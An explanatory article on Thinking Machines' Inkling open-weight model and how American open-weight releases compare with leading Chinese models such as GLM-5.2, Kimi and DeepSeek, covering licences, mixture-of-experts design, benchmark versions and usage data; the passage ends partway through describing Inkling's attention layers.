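# Thinking Machines' Inkling as an American challenge to Chinese open-weight AI models

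## Open-weight models and how Chinese labs came to lead them

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, the San Francisco company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, a large AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies made the strongest models of that kind at the time, and *Fortune* and other outlets presented Inkling as the American answer to them. Whether that description was fair depends a good deal on how far ahead the Chinese labs were by that summer, and on what counts as being ahead.

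### What an open-weight model is

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, until the model is good at continuing that text. The trained weights then determine the model's output. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and a million tokens are roughly 750,000 words. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token.

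The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file that contains the model's weights. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude, the file stays on servers that the maker or a partner controls, and customers send text in and get text back.

People often use the term "open source" loosely to describe open-weight models. Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to rebuild it. The equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code, which a lab can keep secret while publishing the weights. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further, but can't rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. The loose usage is widespread, including in research. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) labels a model open source whenever its weights are public.

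The labs' licences also differ. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 carry the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot AI releases its Kimi K2 models under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial products to credit Kimi. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this licence "not quite open source". MiniMax went further and restricted commercial use of M2.7.

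Most of the models discussed here are mixtures of experts. Parts of the network consist of many sub-networks, called "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, but only about 40 billion are active per token. Since the computing work per token depends mainly on the active parameters, such a model costs far less to run than its total size suggests. MiniMax's M2 is an extreme case, with 10 billion active parameters out of about 200 billion. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) links M2's low price to that ratio.

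Using only some experts for each token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be loaded. GLM-5, which is the same size as GLM-5.2, needs about 1,490 gigabytes just to hold its weights (744 billion numbers at two bytes each). Anyone can download a model this size, but it won't fit on a laptop, and a firm without a rack of AI chips has to rent the model from a hosting company.

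After a model's initial training on raw data, post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can make a large difference. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has the same architecture and number of parameters as the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) treats it as another example of post-training driving the gains in reasoning and long tool-using tasks.

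Fine-tuning is further training that a user gives a finished model on their own data or task. A company can use it to build a product from another company's model. In March 2026 users noticed that Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, looked like Kimi K2.5 with extra reinforcement learning. Cursor admitted the connection, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, and its founder called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss".

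### Why a company would want the weights

At a business conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, the *Fortune* editor Jeremy Kahn found Asian executives much more interested in controlling their data and costs than in having the very best model. In *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open source AI*, Kahn (2025) reports that Chan Yip Pang of the investment firm Vertex Ventures tells startups to build their core product on open models. Closed-model companies also offer fine-tuning on a customer's data and usually promise not to use that data elsewhere, but, Chan said, "you never know what happens behind the scenes." Jinhui Yuan, who runs the hosting company SiliconFlow, said most of his customers could beat closed models on a specific task by fine-tuning an open one. Yuan sells that service, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat, but it is plausible because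 a firm with a narrow task doesn't need a model that is good at everything else.

Open-weight models also protect customers from losing access, since nobody can cut them off from a model already on their own machines. In June 2026, US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models.

American and European executives, by contrast, mostly told Kahn that they preferred closed models. He put the closed models' advantage on key software benchmarks at about 8% at the time, enough to decide whether a system is good enough to deploy for some tasks. These executives also trusted closed models' safety guardrails more. Cassandra Goh, a Malaysian executive at Silverlake Axis, responded that a company has to screen any model's inputs and outputs, whether the model is open or closed.

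GLM-5.2 is cheaper to use than GPT-5.5, but by less than the list prices suggest. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that nearly every host charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, against $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. That is almost a sevenfold difference on output, but models differ in how many tokens they use per task, and GLM-5.2 uses a lot, at 43,000 output tokens. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran both models through the same set of tasks in June 2026, GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per task and GPT-5.5 cost $0.99, a saving of a little over half. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much cheaper than either, at four or five cents per task.

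### The Intelligence Index and OpenRouter

People arguing about who leads often compare how well models do on tests and how much developers use them.

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 16 June 2026, half the score comes from three tests in which the model acts as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools. In the most heavily weighted test, at 20%, models do realistic office work; other AI models compare the results, and the comparisons produce a chess-style rating on which human performance is set at 1000. In the second, the model works at a computer's command line, and in the third it handles banking cases. The rest of the index covers scientific coding, hard academic questions, long documents, research-level physics, and factual recall, where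 the firm also scores how often a model makes up an answer. The tests are mainly in English and mainly text, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* acknowledges, so the index measures little of a model's ability to use other languages, such as Malay, or to interpret images.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index with harder ones once every leading model gets nearly everything right, because the old tests no longer distinguish between them. Version 4.0, in early 2026, dropped three well-known tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. Version 4.1 dropped another and made three more harder. Each replacement changes every model's score, even though the models haven't changed. For example, MiniMax's M3 scored 55 on 8 June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026), and 44 eight days later under version 4.1. A later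 *MiniMax-M3* listing gives its score as 19.

Old index scores can't be converted into new ones by subtracting a constant, because the change between versions differs from model to model. Between versions 4.0 and 4.1, Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 52 to 44 and moved ahead of it. GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55, so its lead over Kimi K2.6 doubled from 6 points to 12, although neither model had been retrained. A claim that open models are "six points behind" is therefore unclear unless it names the version. For this reason, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka dates every copy he takes of the index, and he uses it only as a broad check on a new release.

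OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that more than five million developers used it. OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by tokens processed, counting both users' input and the models' output. These rankings are one of the few public records of which models people choose, rather than which score well on benchmarks.

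The data come from only one marketplace, though. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describe the data as representative of usage, but acknowledge in their limitations section that they exclude enterprise usage, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. Leaving out a bank that runs Qwen on its own servers understates the use of open models, while leaving out a bank that contracts directly with Anthropic understates the use of closed ones, and outsiders don't know which effect is larger.

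Token counts also measure how much text a model processes, not how much money developers spend or how many tasks they finish. A cheap model attracts bulk work that nobody would pay a premium model to do, and a long-winded model uses more tokens for the same work. Around mid-2025, more than half of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter was role-play and storytelling. A large token share is good evidence that developers like a model's price for some purpose, but weaker evidence that they think the model is the best.

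### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

Artificial Analysis dates Chinese leadership in open models to DeepSeek's releases of late 2024. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab attached to a Chinese hedge fund, drew wider attention in January 2025 when it published R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 and DeepSeek's V3 model performed about as well as American models, and DeepSeek said it had trained them on a tiny budget. Washington had been restricting China's access to the best AI chips since 2022 to keep an American lead. Gordon (2026) writes in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that DeepSeek "punched a hole in that strategy".

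Other Chinese labs followed, and by the summer of 2025 Baidu, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had all published open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July, had a trillion parameters. The influence of Alibaba's Qwen family came more from a steady run of releases that people built on than from holding the top score. Airbnb, for example, said in 2025 that it used Qwen for customer service.

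The United States regained the open-weight lead once, in August 2025, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. MiniMax's M2 matched it in October, and Kimi K2 Thinking passed both in November. The lead then passed among Chinese labs, while Meta, until then the main American publisher of large open models, was pulling back from releasing them. The scores below are from Artificial Analysis around the time of each release, and only scores from the same version of its index are comparable.

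| Date | Model | Maker | Score | Index version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 61 | before 4.0 |
| October 2025 | MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 61 | before 4.0 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 67 | before 4.0 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 47 | 4.0 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 50 | 4.0 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 54 | 4.0 |
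| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 52 | 4.0 |
| June 2026 | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 55 | 4.0 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | 4.1 |

Kimi K2.5 was the first leading open-weight model to accept images, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes as removing a critical barrier to adoption. Two weeks later, GLM-5 became the first open-weight model to reach 50 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the company's first new architecture since V3 and, at 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice V3's size. One serious fault of V4 Pro was that it made up an answer 94% of the time when it didn't know the right one.

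Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows that all ten of the highest-scoring open-weight models were Chinese by the end of April 2026. The best open model was 6 points behind the best closed one, compared with about 13 points a year earlier, when a version of DeepSeek V3 led the open models. The gap had been even smaller on 20 April, when Kimi K2.6 came out. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) put it three points behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but OpenAI then released GPT-5.5. The gap has often followed this pattern, narrowing when a Chinese lab releases a model and widening soon after when a better closed model comes out.

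The average also made the open models look a little better than they were. On research-level physics problems, the three best open models got between 4% and 12% right, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5. On the hardest command-line tasks, they scored 43% to 46%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model at the start of July 2026. Sources give its release date as either 13 or 16 June. Willison explains that Z.ai gave paying subscribers to its coding plan access on the 13th and published the weights on the 16th. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists 16 June as its release date on Hugging Face, the site where labs usually post weights. The 16th is the sensible date for an open-weight model, because the weights were not public until then.

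GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, seven points ahead of MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). It beat its predecessor, GLM-5.1, by 11 points at the same size, so most of the gain probably came from better training. It matched GPT-5.5 on the office-work test, but on the whole index it trailed GPT-5.5 by four points, Claude Opus 4.8 by five, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable that week, by nine. It reads only text. At least on tests, GLM-5.2 was the model any American open-weight model had to match that summer.

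Use of Chinese open-weight models rose later than their benchmark scores, but it rose quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues found that these models handled as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their weekly share averaged 13.0% over the year, slightly below the 13.7% for open models from everywhere else. In total, however, DeepSeek alone processed 14.4 trillion tokens and Qwen 5.6 trillion, against 4.0 trillion for Meta's Llama. The totals favor Chinese models more than the weekly average does, probably because their share rose in the second half of the year, when OpenRouter had more traffic.

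Chinese models passed American ones in token usage on OpenRouter for the first time in the last week of February 2026, according to *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026) by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. MiniMax's M2.5 led with about 1.7 trillion tokens that week, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with just under a trillion. Developers evidently found M2.5 good enough for its price, though it was far from the best model available. *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) shows that it scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

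American companies also used Chinese models. According to CNBC figures cited by Park on the news site Forkast, Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026, the share was at least 30% every week, and it had peaked at 46% by early July.

Academic papers provide evidence from outside the marketplace and can capture the use of models that people run on their own machines. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that, among papers using a single model family, Qwen accounts for 49.9% of open-weight choices and Chinese models together for 60.5%. Of all these single-family papers, 22.0% use Qwen, 1.9% use Google's open model Gemma and 0.7% use gpt-oss. This lead is more durable than one on a benchmark, since researchers tend to build on what earlier researchers used.

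### Why Chinese labs give the weights away

The companies give several reasons for publishing models that are expensive to train. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told analysts in February 2025 that when a model is open "people naturally want to try it out of curiosity". Alibaba executives argue that Qwen brings customers to the company's cloud computing business. Gordon reports both explanations in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*. Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, has given a more idealistic reason, saying that open models lower the barriers to AI and make it "truly a public good".

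The cloud argument is the most convincing of these because it explains where the money comes from. But it applies only to companies with a large cloud business, so it can't be the whole explanation for Moonshot or Z.ai.

Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, gave a more general explanation in July 2025. A lab at the front can charge a premium for access to its model, so it has little reason to give the model to competitors. A lab that "can't compete at the frontier" gives up much less by publishing, and it can show how advanced it is and earn goodwill, which Toner regards as a source of soft power. Gordon adds that pride is also a motive, because open release lets users abroad test Chinese models for themselves, which helps a tech sector that outsiders have long dismissed as a copycat.

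By 2026 the commercial ambitions were clearer. Gordon writes that Chinese labs accept thin margins to win market share and make their models a de facto standard. Z.ai is courting governments that want AI they can run on domestic hardware. The company announced GLM-5.2 within days of the American cut-off of Anthropic's models and took advantage of the timing, declaring in a post that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". Beijing also sees a soft-power benefit, according to Gordon.

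If labs publish because they are behind, as Toner argues, they should release their models less freely as they catch up, which is a concern for anyone building on them. There were small signs of this by mid-2026. MiniMax had put its commercial restriction on M2.7, and it sold access to M3 before releasing the weights. Z.ai kept its vision model, GLM-5V-Turbo, closed. It published GLM-5.2 in full under a very permissive licence, but subscribers got access three days earlier, and Z.ai was the only provider for just those three days. By 17 June, Willison could choose among nine providers on OpenRouter, nearly all charging the same price.

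## American open-weight models before Inkling

In the summer of 2026 the strongest AI models were American, but customers could use them only through a service. The American models that anyone could download were weaker. They came from a chipmaker, a 30-person startup and IBM, and from OpenAI and Google, which published smaller models alongside their closed ones. Two years earlier the United States had also led in open-weight models, mostly because of Meta.

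### Llama 4 and Meta's retreat

Researchers and startups built on Meta's Llama models by default in 2023 and 2024. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, says Llama 3 was ahead of every downloadable Chinese model in July 2024. In August 2024, 44% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations of open models on the Hugging Face site started from a Llama model, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

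Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, after DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had raised the standard. It published two models, Scout and Maverick, and described a third, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. They were Meta's first mixtures of experts and accepted images as well as text. Maverick, the stronger of the published pair, was a general assistant that could run on a single server. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) claims that Maverick did about as well as DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters.

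*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that Meta's licence limited commercial use to businesses with fewer than 700 million monthly users. Few companies are that big, but every company's lawyers still have to review a custom licence. Lambert thinks the simpler licences on Qwen and other Chinese models removed a barrier to using them.

The reception was poor. Meta had advertised a high score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. According to VentureBeat, Yann LeCun, a former Meta researcher, later admitted that the company had used several specialised versions to inflate its benchmark scores. Meta never released Behemoth.

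Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Lambert and Brand had figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, so the zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten. Older Llama models kept their users elsewhere. In May 2026, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 generation still had more downloads than any other model of its size.

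On 30 July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about AI that surpasses people at everything. He wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept it closed. Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

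### Why the best models stayed closed

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, which Helen Toner argues gives them little reason to release the weights. If they did, any hosting company could sell the same models without having paid to train them, as happened with GLM-5.2, and rivals could fine-tune them into competing products.

The other argument is about safety. A company can block a customer who uses its closed model to plan a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. AI safety experts disagree about whether that makes closed models the more responsible choice (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*), since open release also lets many more people examine a model for faults.

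Meta is an exception because it doesn't depend on selling access to models. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". He had also said that a big enough jump in ability might make open release unsafe, so his 2025 letter wasn't a complete reversal. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes the multibillion-dollar overhaul of its AI organisation that Meta had begun by the time of Muse Spark to keep pace with rivals. A company that spends that much has more reason to keep the results from competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change was about safety.

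### Washington and the ATOM Project

A week before Zuckerberg's letter, the Trump administration endorsed open models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, has a section on encouraging them. It calls for "leading open models founded on American values" (quoted by FedScoop) and argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and academic research.

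The plan's call for more open-sourcing surprised people because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). The plan recommended that federal agencies work with universities and other researchers on developing and evaluating AI, but it didn't require any company to publish anything. Lambert welcomed the change of tone but wrote that the country still had "a long way to go" in backing it with models.

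On 4 August 2025 Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, which called for at least one American lab devoted to open models and equipped with 10,000 or more leading AI chips. Slashdot reported that he put the cost of the chips at $100 million or more. Five Chinese labs were then releasing open models at least as good as the best American one, while the United States was relying on Meta alone. Lambert argued that it was unreasonable to expect one company to beat several competitors every time.

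He wanted the chips in one place because a lab needs to run many experiments while it trains its main model. For the same reason, he thought the $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3 was misleading about the cost of developing such a model. He believed that splitting the money among many small projects would produce no leading model.

The argument for spending the money was mostly about research. Scientists need models they can inspect and retrain, and much of the work on reinforcement learning for reasoning used Alibaba's Qwen, so American researchers were learning how to improve a Chinese model. Lambert also mentioned fears of hidden backdoors and censored answers in Chinese models. He had a stake in the outcome because he worked on Olmo, the open models of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. But his claim that the American side had depended on one company looks right, because Llama's share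 fell quickly and there was little to replace it.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025, the day after Lambert's launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted after DeepSeek released R1 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. He now spoke of "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values".

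OpenAI's gpt-oss models were cheaper, more accessible alternatives to its best models, which stayed closed, including GPT-5, released later the same week. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. It fits on a single high-end AI chip, while the biggest Chinese models need a rack of them. Users can set it to reason briefly or at length, depending on how much time and money a task is worth.

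The model gpt-oss-120b was downloaded far more often than others of its size. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most-downloaded model in its size class, measured at the same number of days after release. gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model after a week and 20 times as many after six months. By 23 May 2026 it had reached 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the next model in its class. Download counts overstate the number of users because they include automated requests, but this also applies to the other models.

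Few academic papers used it, however, and its lead on the Intelligence Index lasted only until October 2025.

### Midha's forecast and the models of 2026

On or just before 27 October 2025, Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a *Fortune* conference in Riyadh that open-source AI was "really China's game right now". He expected a wave of open-weight models from American labs to start in "three, four, or five months" (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'*). By that forecast, the wave should have begun between late January and late March 2026. Midha credited the AI Action Plan, which he thought would free researchers from worrying about 50 different sets of state rules. He had campaigned against state AI laws himself, including one in New York.

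The first large American open-weight model of 2026 was Trinity Large, from Arcee, a San Francisco startup with about 30 employees. Arcee had raised a little under $50 million in total and spent $20 million of it on one 33-day training run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers routes a token to only 4 of 256 experts. Arcee released a preview in January under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. It also published a version from partway through training, before the model had learned to follow instructions, so that researchers and regulated firms could start from something closer to raw data.

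Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, said large organisations had told the company they "were unable to use Chinese based architectures". However, Trinity's architecture draws heavily on Chinese work. Sirovatka and colleagues write that its expert layers follow a DeepSeek design, and that part of the code for splitting text into tokens comes directly from DeepSeek V3. Presumably these customers objected more to Chinese weights, which they couldn't fully inspect, than to published Chinese ideas.

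Early users found the preview underwhelming at long tasks that required tools. Arcee responded in April by releasing a version that reasons before it replies, and promoted it as "the strongest open model ever released outside of China", according to Data Phoenix. The claim seems to rest on Arcee's own benchmark comparison. The new version scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of agent work, against 93.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but on a harder coding test it scored 63.2 against Opus's 75.6.

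Trinity's preview handled 80.6 billion tokens on OpenRouter on 1 March, one of its busiest days. VentureBeat called it the most-used open model in the United States, while Data Phoenix said only that it led there for work with OpenClaw, a popular agent program. MiniMax's M2.5 had averaged about 240 billion tokens a day in the last week of February, about three times Trinity's 1 March total.

Google released four Gemma 4 models on 2 April 2026. The smallest can run on a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer, and the largest, with 31 billion parameters, is suited to a workstation. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) calls the Apache 2.0 licence a significant shift from earlier Gemma releases. The 31-billion-parameter model ranked third among all open models on Arena (formerly LMArena). In *Google has released Gemma 4*, Ríos (2026) wrote, "For once the open-source AI community has something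 to celebrate that isn't Chinese!"

Arena records which answers people prefer in ordinary chat. On version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which tests harder work, the same Gemma model scored 39, against 54 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. That is impressive for a model about a thirtieth the size of Moonshot's trillion-parameter K2, but it doesn't make Gemma a substitute for the largest models.

IBM designed Granite 4.0 for an even narrower purpose, serving businesses that process large volumes of documents and care about legal compliance and hardware costs. VentureBeat recommends it for that work but notes its lower benchmark scores. IBM's open models gained 8.6 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February alone.

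### Nemotron 3 Ultra, and why a chipmaker gives models away

NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips that AI companies train on, announced its Nemotron 3 family of models in December 2025, in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra. Super, the middle size, has 120 billion parameters and was released by March. Two weeks after its release, it had 19 times as many downloads as the benchmark model for its size and age, about as strong a start as gpt-oss-120b's.

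Ultra followed on 4 June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and NVIDIA built it for agents that work on one task for a long time. These agents accumulate a lot of text. In a standard model, attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. Ultra replaces many of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which keep a compact running summary of the text, and retains some attention for precise recall. It ran about three times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Artificial Analysis' tests.

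Nemotron Ultra was unusually open. NVIDIA released its weights, training data, training recipes and reinforcement learning environments, all under a permissive licence called OpenMDW. NVIDIA trained Ultra from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, so VentureBeat's April description of the Nemotron family as modified versions of Qwen doesn't apply to it.

Ultra was the most capable American open-weight model, but it was well behind the best Chinese one. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Ultra scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, six points behind Kimi K2.6. In NVIDIA's own tests, the two tied on PinchBench, but Ultra completed 54% of a set of command-line coding tasks, compared with 67% for Kimi.

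The Batch attributes the giveaway to NVIDIA's main business, selling chips. If a few closed labs controlled AI, adoption would be slower and NVIDIA would sell fewer chips. Developers who build on a model tuned for NVIDIA's hardware are also likely to keep buying that hardware. For example, NVIDIA trained Ultra in its own four-bit number format and recommends running it in that format.

NVIDIA's motive for releasing open models is more durable than Meta's was, because every free model that becomes popular creates demand for NVIDIA's products. But the model doesn't have to be the best, or even American, for NVIDIA to benefit, since companies also buy its chips to run Chinese models such as GLM-5.2.

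### How the forecast held up, and what was missing

The table lists the main large or high-scoring American releases. Index scores are from version 4.0, on which Kimi K2.6 scored 54.

| Released | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Meta's own | – |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 5.1 billion | permissive | 33 |
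| January 2026 | Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 | – |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | 39 |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 | 48 |

Midha was roughly right about the timing. Trinity Large and Nemotron 3 Super came out by the end of the window he predicted, Gemma 4 came out less than a week after it, and Nemotron 3 Ultra followed in June. Whether these releases amount to a wave is a matter of judgment, but the number of serious American open models had clearly grown between his prediction and July 2026.

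His explanation is less convincing. McQuade talked about customers who couldn't use Chinese models, and NVIDIA had chips to sell, so neither needed the AI Action Plan as a reason. The larger comeback he expected hadn't happened either. Chinese open models' lead over American ones grew from 23 million total downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026.

By early July, the American field was strongest in models that fit on one chip or one workstation. Its only top-end model was Ultra, which was smaller than GLM-5.2, far smaller than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and scored below both. Ultra and Trinity read only text, so a developer who wanted a large American open model that could also interpret images had to use Llama 4, by then 15 months old. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list of the ten most-downloaded models above 250 billion parameters has two American entries, both versions of Llama 3.1,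 which Meta released in July 2024.

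## What Thinking Machines released in July 2026, and what it took from Chinese models

Inkling gave developers an alternative to Llama 4, another large American open-weight model that could interpret images. Inkling also accepted audio. It was the first general-purpose model Thinking Machines had released. The company trained it from scratch, but took part of the design from DeepSeek and some of the training data from a Moonshot model.

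### The company and its fine-tuning service

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her co-founders had all worked at OpenAI too, including John Schulman, who had helped found it, and Lilian Weng, a vice president of research who focused on safety. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* puts the early team at roughly 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI.

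The startup raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a product. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* calls this a record for a seed round, a startup's first big investment. Dong Jing's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, names Andreessen Horowitz, NVIDIA, AMD and the trading firm Jane Street among the investors. When Anjney Midha forecast a wave of American models, his firm had already invested in a lab that could help produce it.

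Two co-founders left Thinking Machines early in 2026, and a reported $50 billion funding round stalled, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026). *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that several employees went to Meta, OpenAI and other firms. By July the headcount was back to about 200, and the company had a deal with NVIDIA for a gigawatt of computing power.

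Until Inkling, the company's main product was Tinker, which it launched on 1 October 2025 with support for more than half a dozen open models (SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025)). Customers supply the data and decide how to train on it, and Tinker spreads the training over many chips. Mantic, which trains models to forecast world events, was an early customer.

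Thinking Machines' best example of a customised open model was built on a Chinese one. Its best-known customer, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen on its own financial expertise. The resulting model scored 84.7% on tests of financial reasoning. It beat the top closed models at about a fourteenth of the cost, according to *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling to Challenge Chinese Open Source Dominance*. Bridgewater and Thinking Machines ran that evaluation themselves, as The Next Web points out. Cai of Reuters mentions that the model was based on Qwen, but several other accounts leave this out.

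Thinking Machines says it took about nine months to ship a product and earn money from it, compared with about five years for OpenAI and three for Anthropic. *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling* applies the nine-month figure to Inkling itself. Those nine months can't start from the company's founding, which was 17 months before Inkling came out, but they would fit a start in October 2025, when Tinker launched.

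### How Inkling processes a token

Inkling turns each token into a list of 6,144 numbers and passes the list through 66 layers, each of which revises it. Each layer consists mainly of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list to predict the next token.

The experts are in the feed-forward part. In the first two layers, every token goes through the same network. Each of the other 64 layers has 256 experts, plus two shared experts that every token uses (Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026)). A small component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks six. The layer then adds the outputs of those six and the two shared experts, giving more weight to the ones with higher scores. Each of these layers has its own router, so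 the selection is made separately in each one.

Without balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Many earlier models were trained with a penalty to discourage this, but the penalty competes with the main goal of predicting text. Inkling's training instead adjusts a small correction to each expert's score, lowering it for overused experts and raising it for underused ones.

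The published figures allow a rough estimate of the size of each expert. Inkling has 64 × 258 = 16,512 experts and uses 64 × 8 = 512 of them, about 3%, for each token, which leaves 16,000 idle. Of its 975 billion parameters, 41 billion are active, so the idle experts hold the other 934 billion, or about 58 million each if all experts are the same size. At that size, experts make up nearly 99% of the model, and everything else, including attention, totals about 11 billion parameters.

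Attention compares each token's "query" with a "key" from every earlier token to determine how much information to take from each. The model has to store the keys, which takes a lot of memory in a long text. In 55 of Inkling's 66 layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, or just under 400 words. The other 11 layers, one in every six, can reach across the whole text, up to a million tokens.

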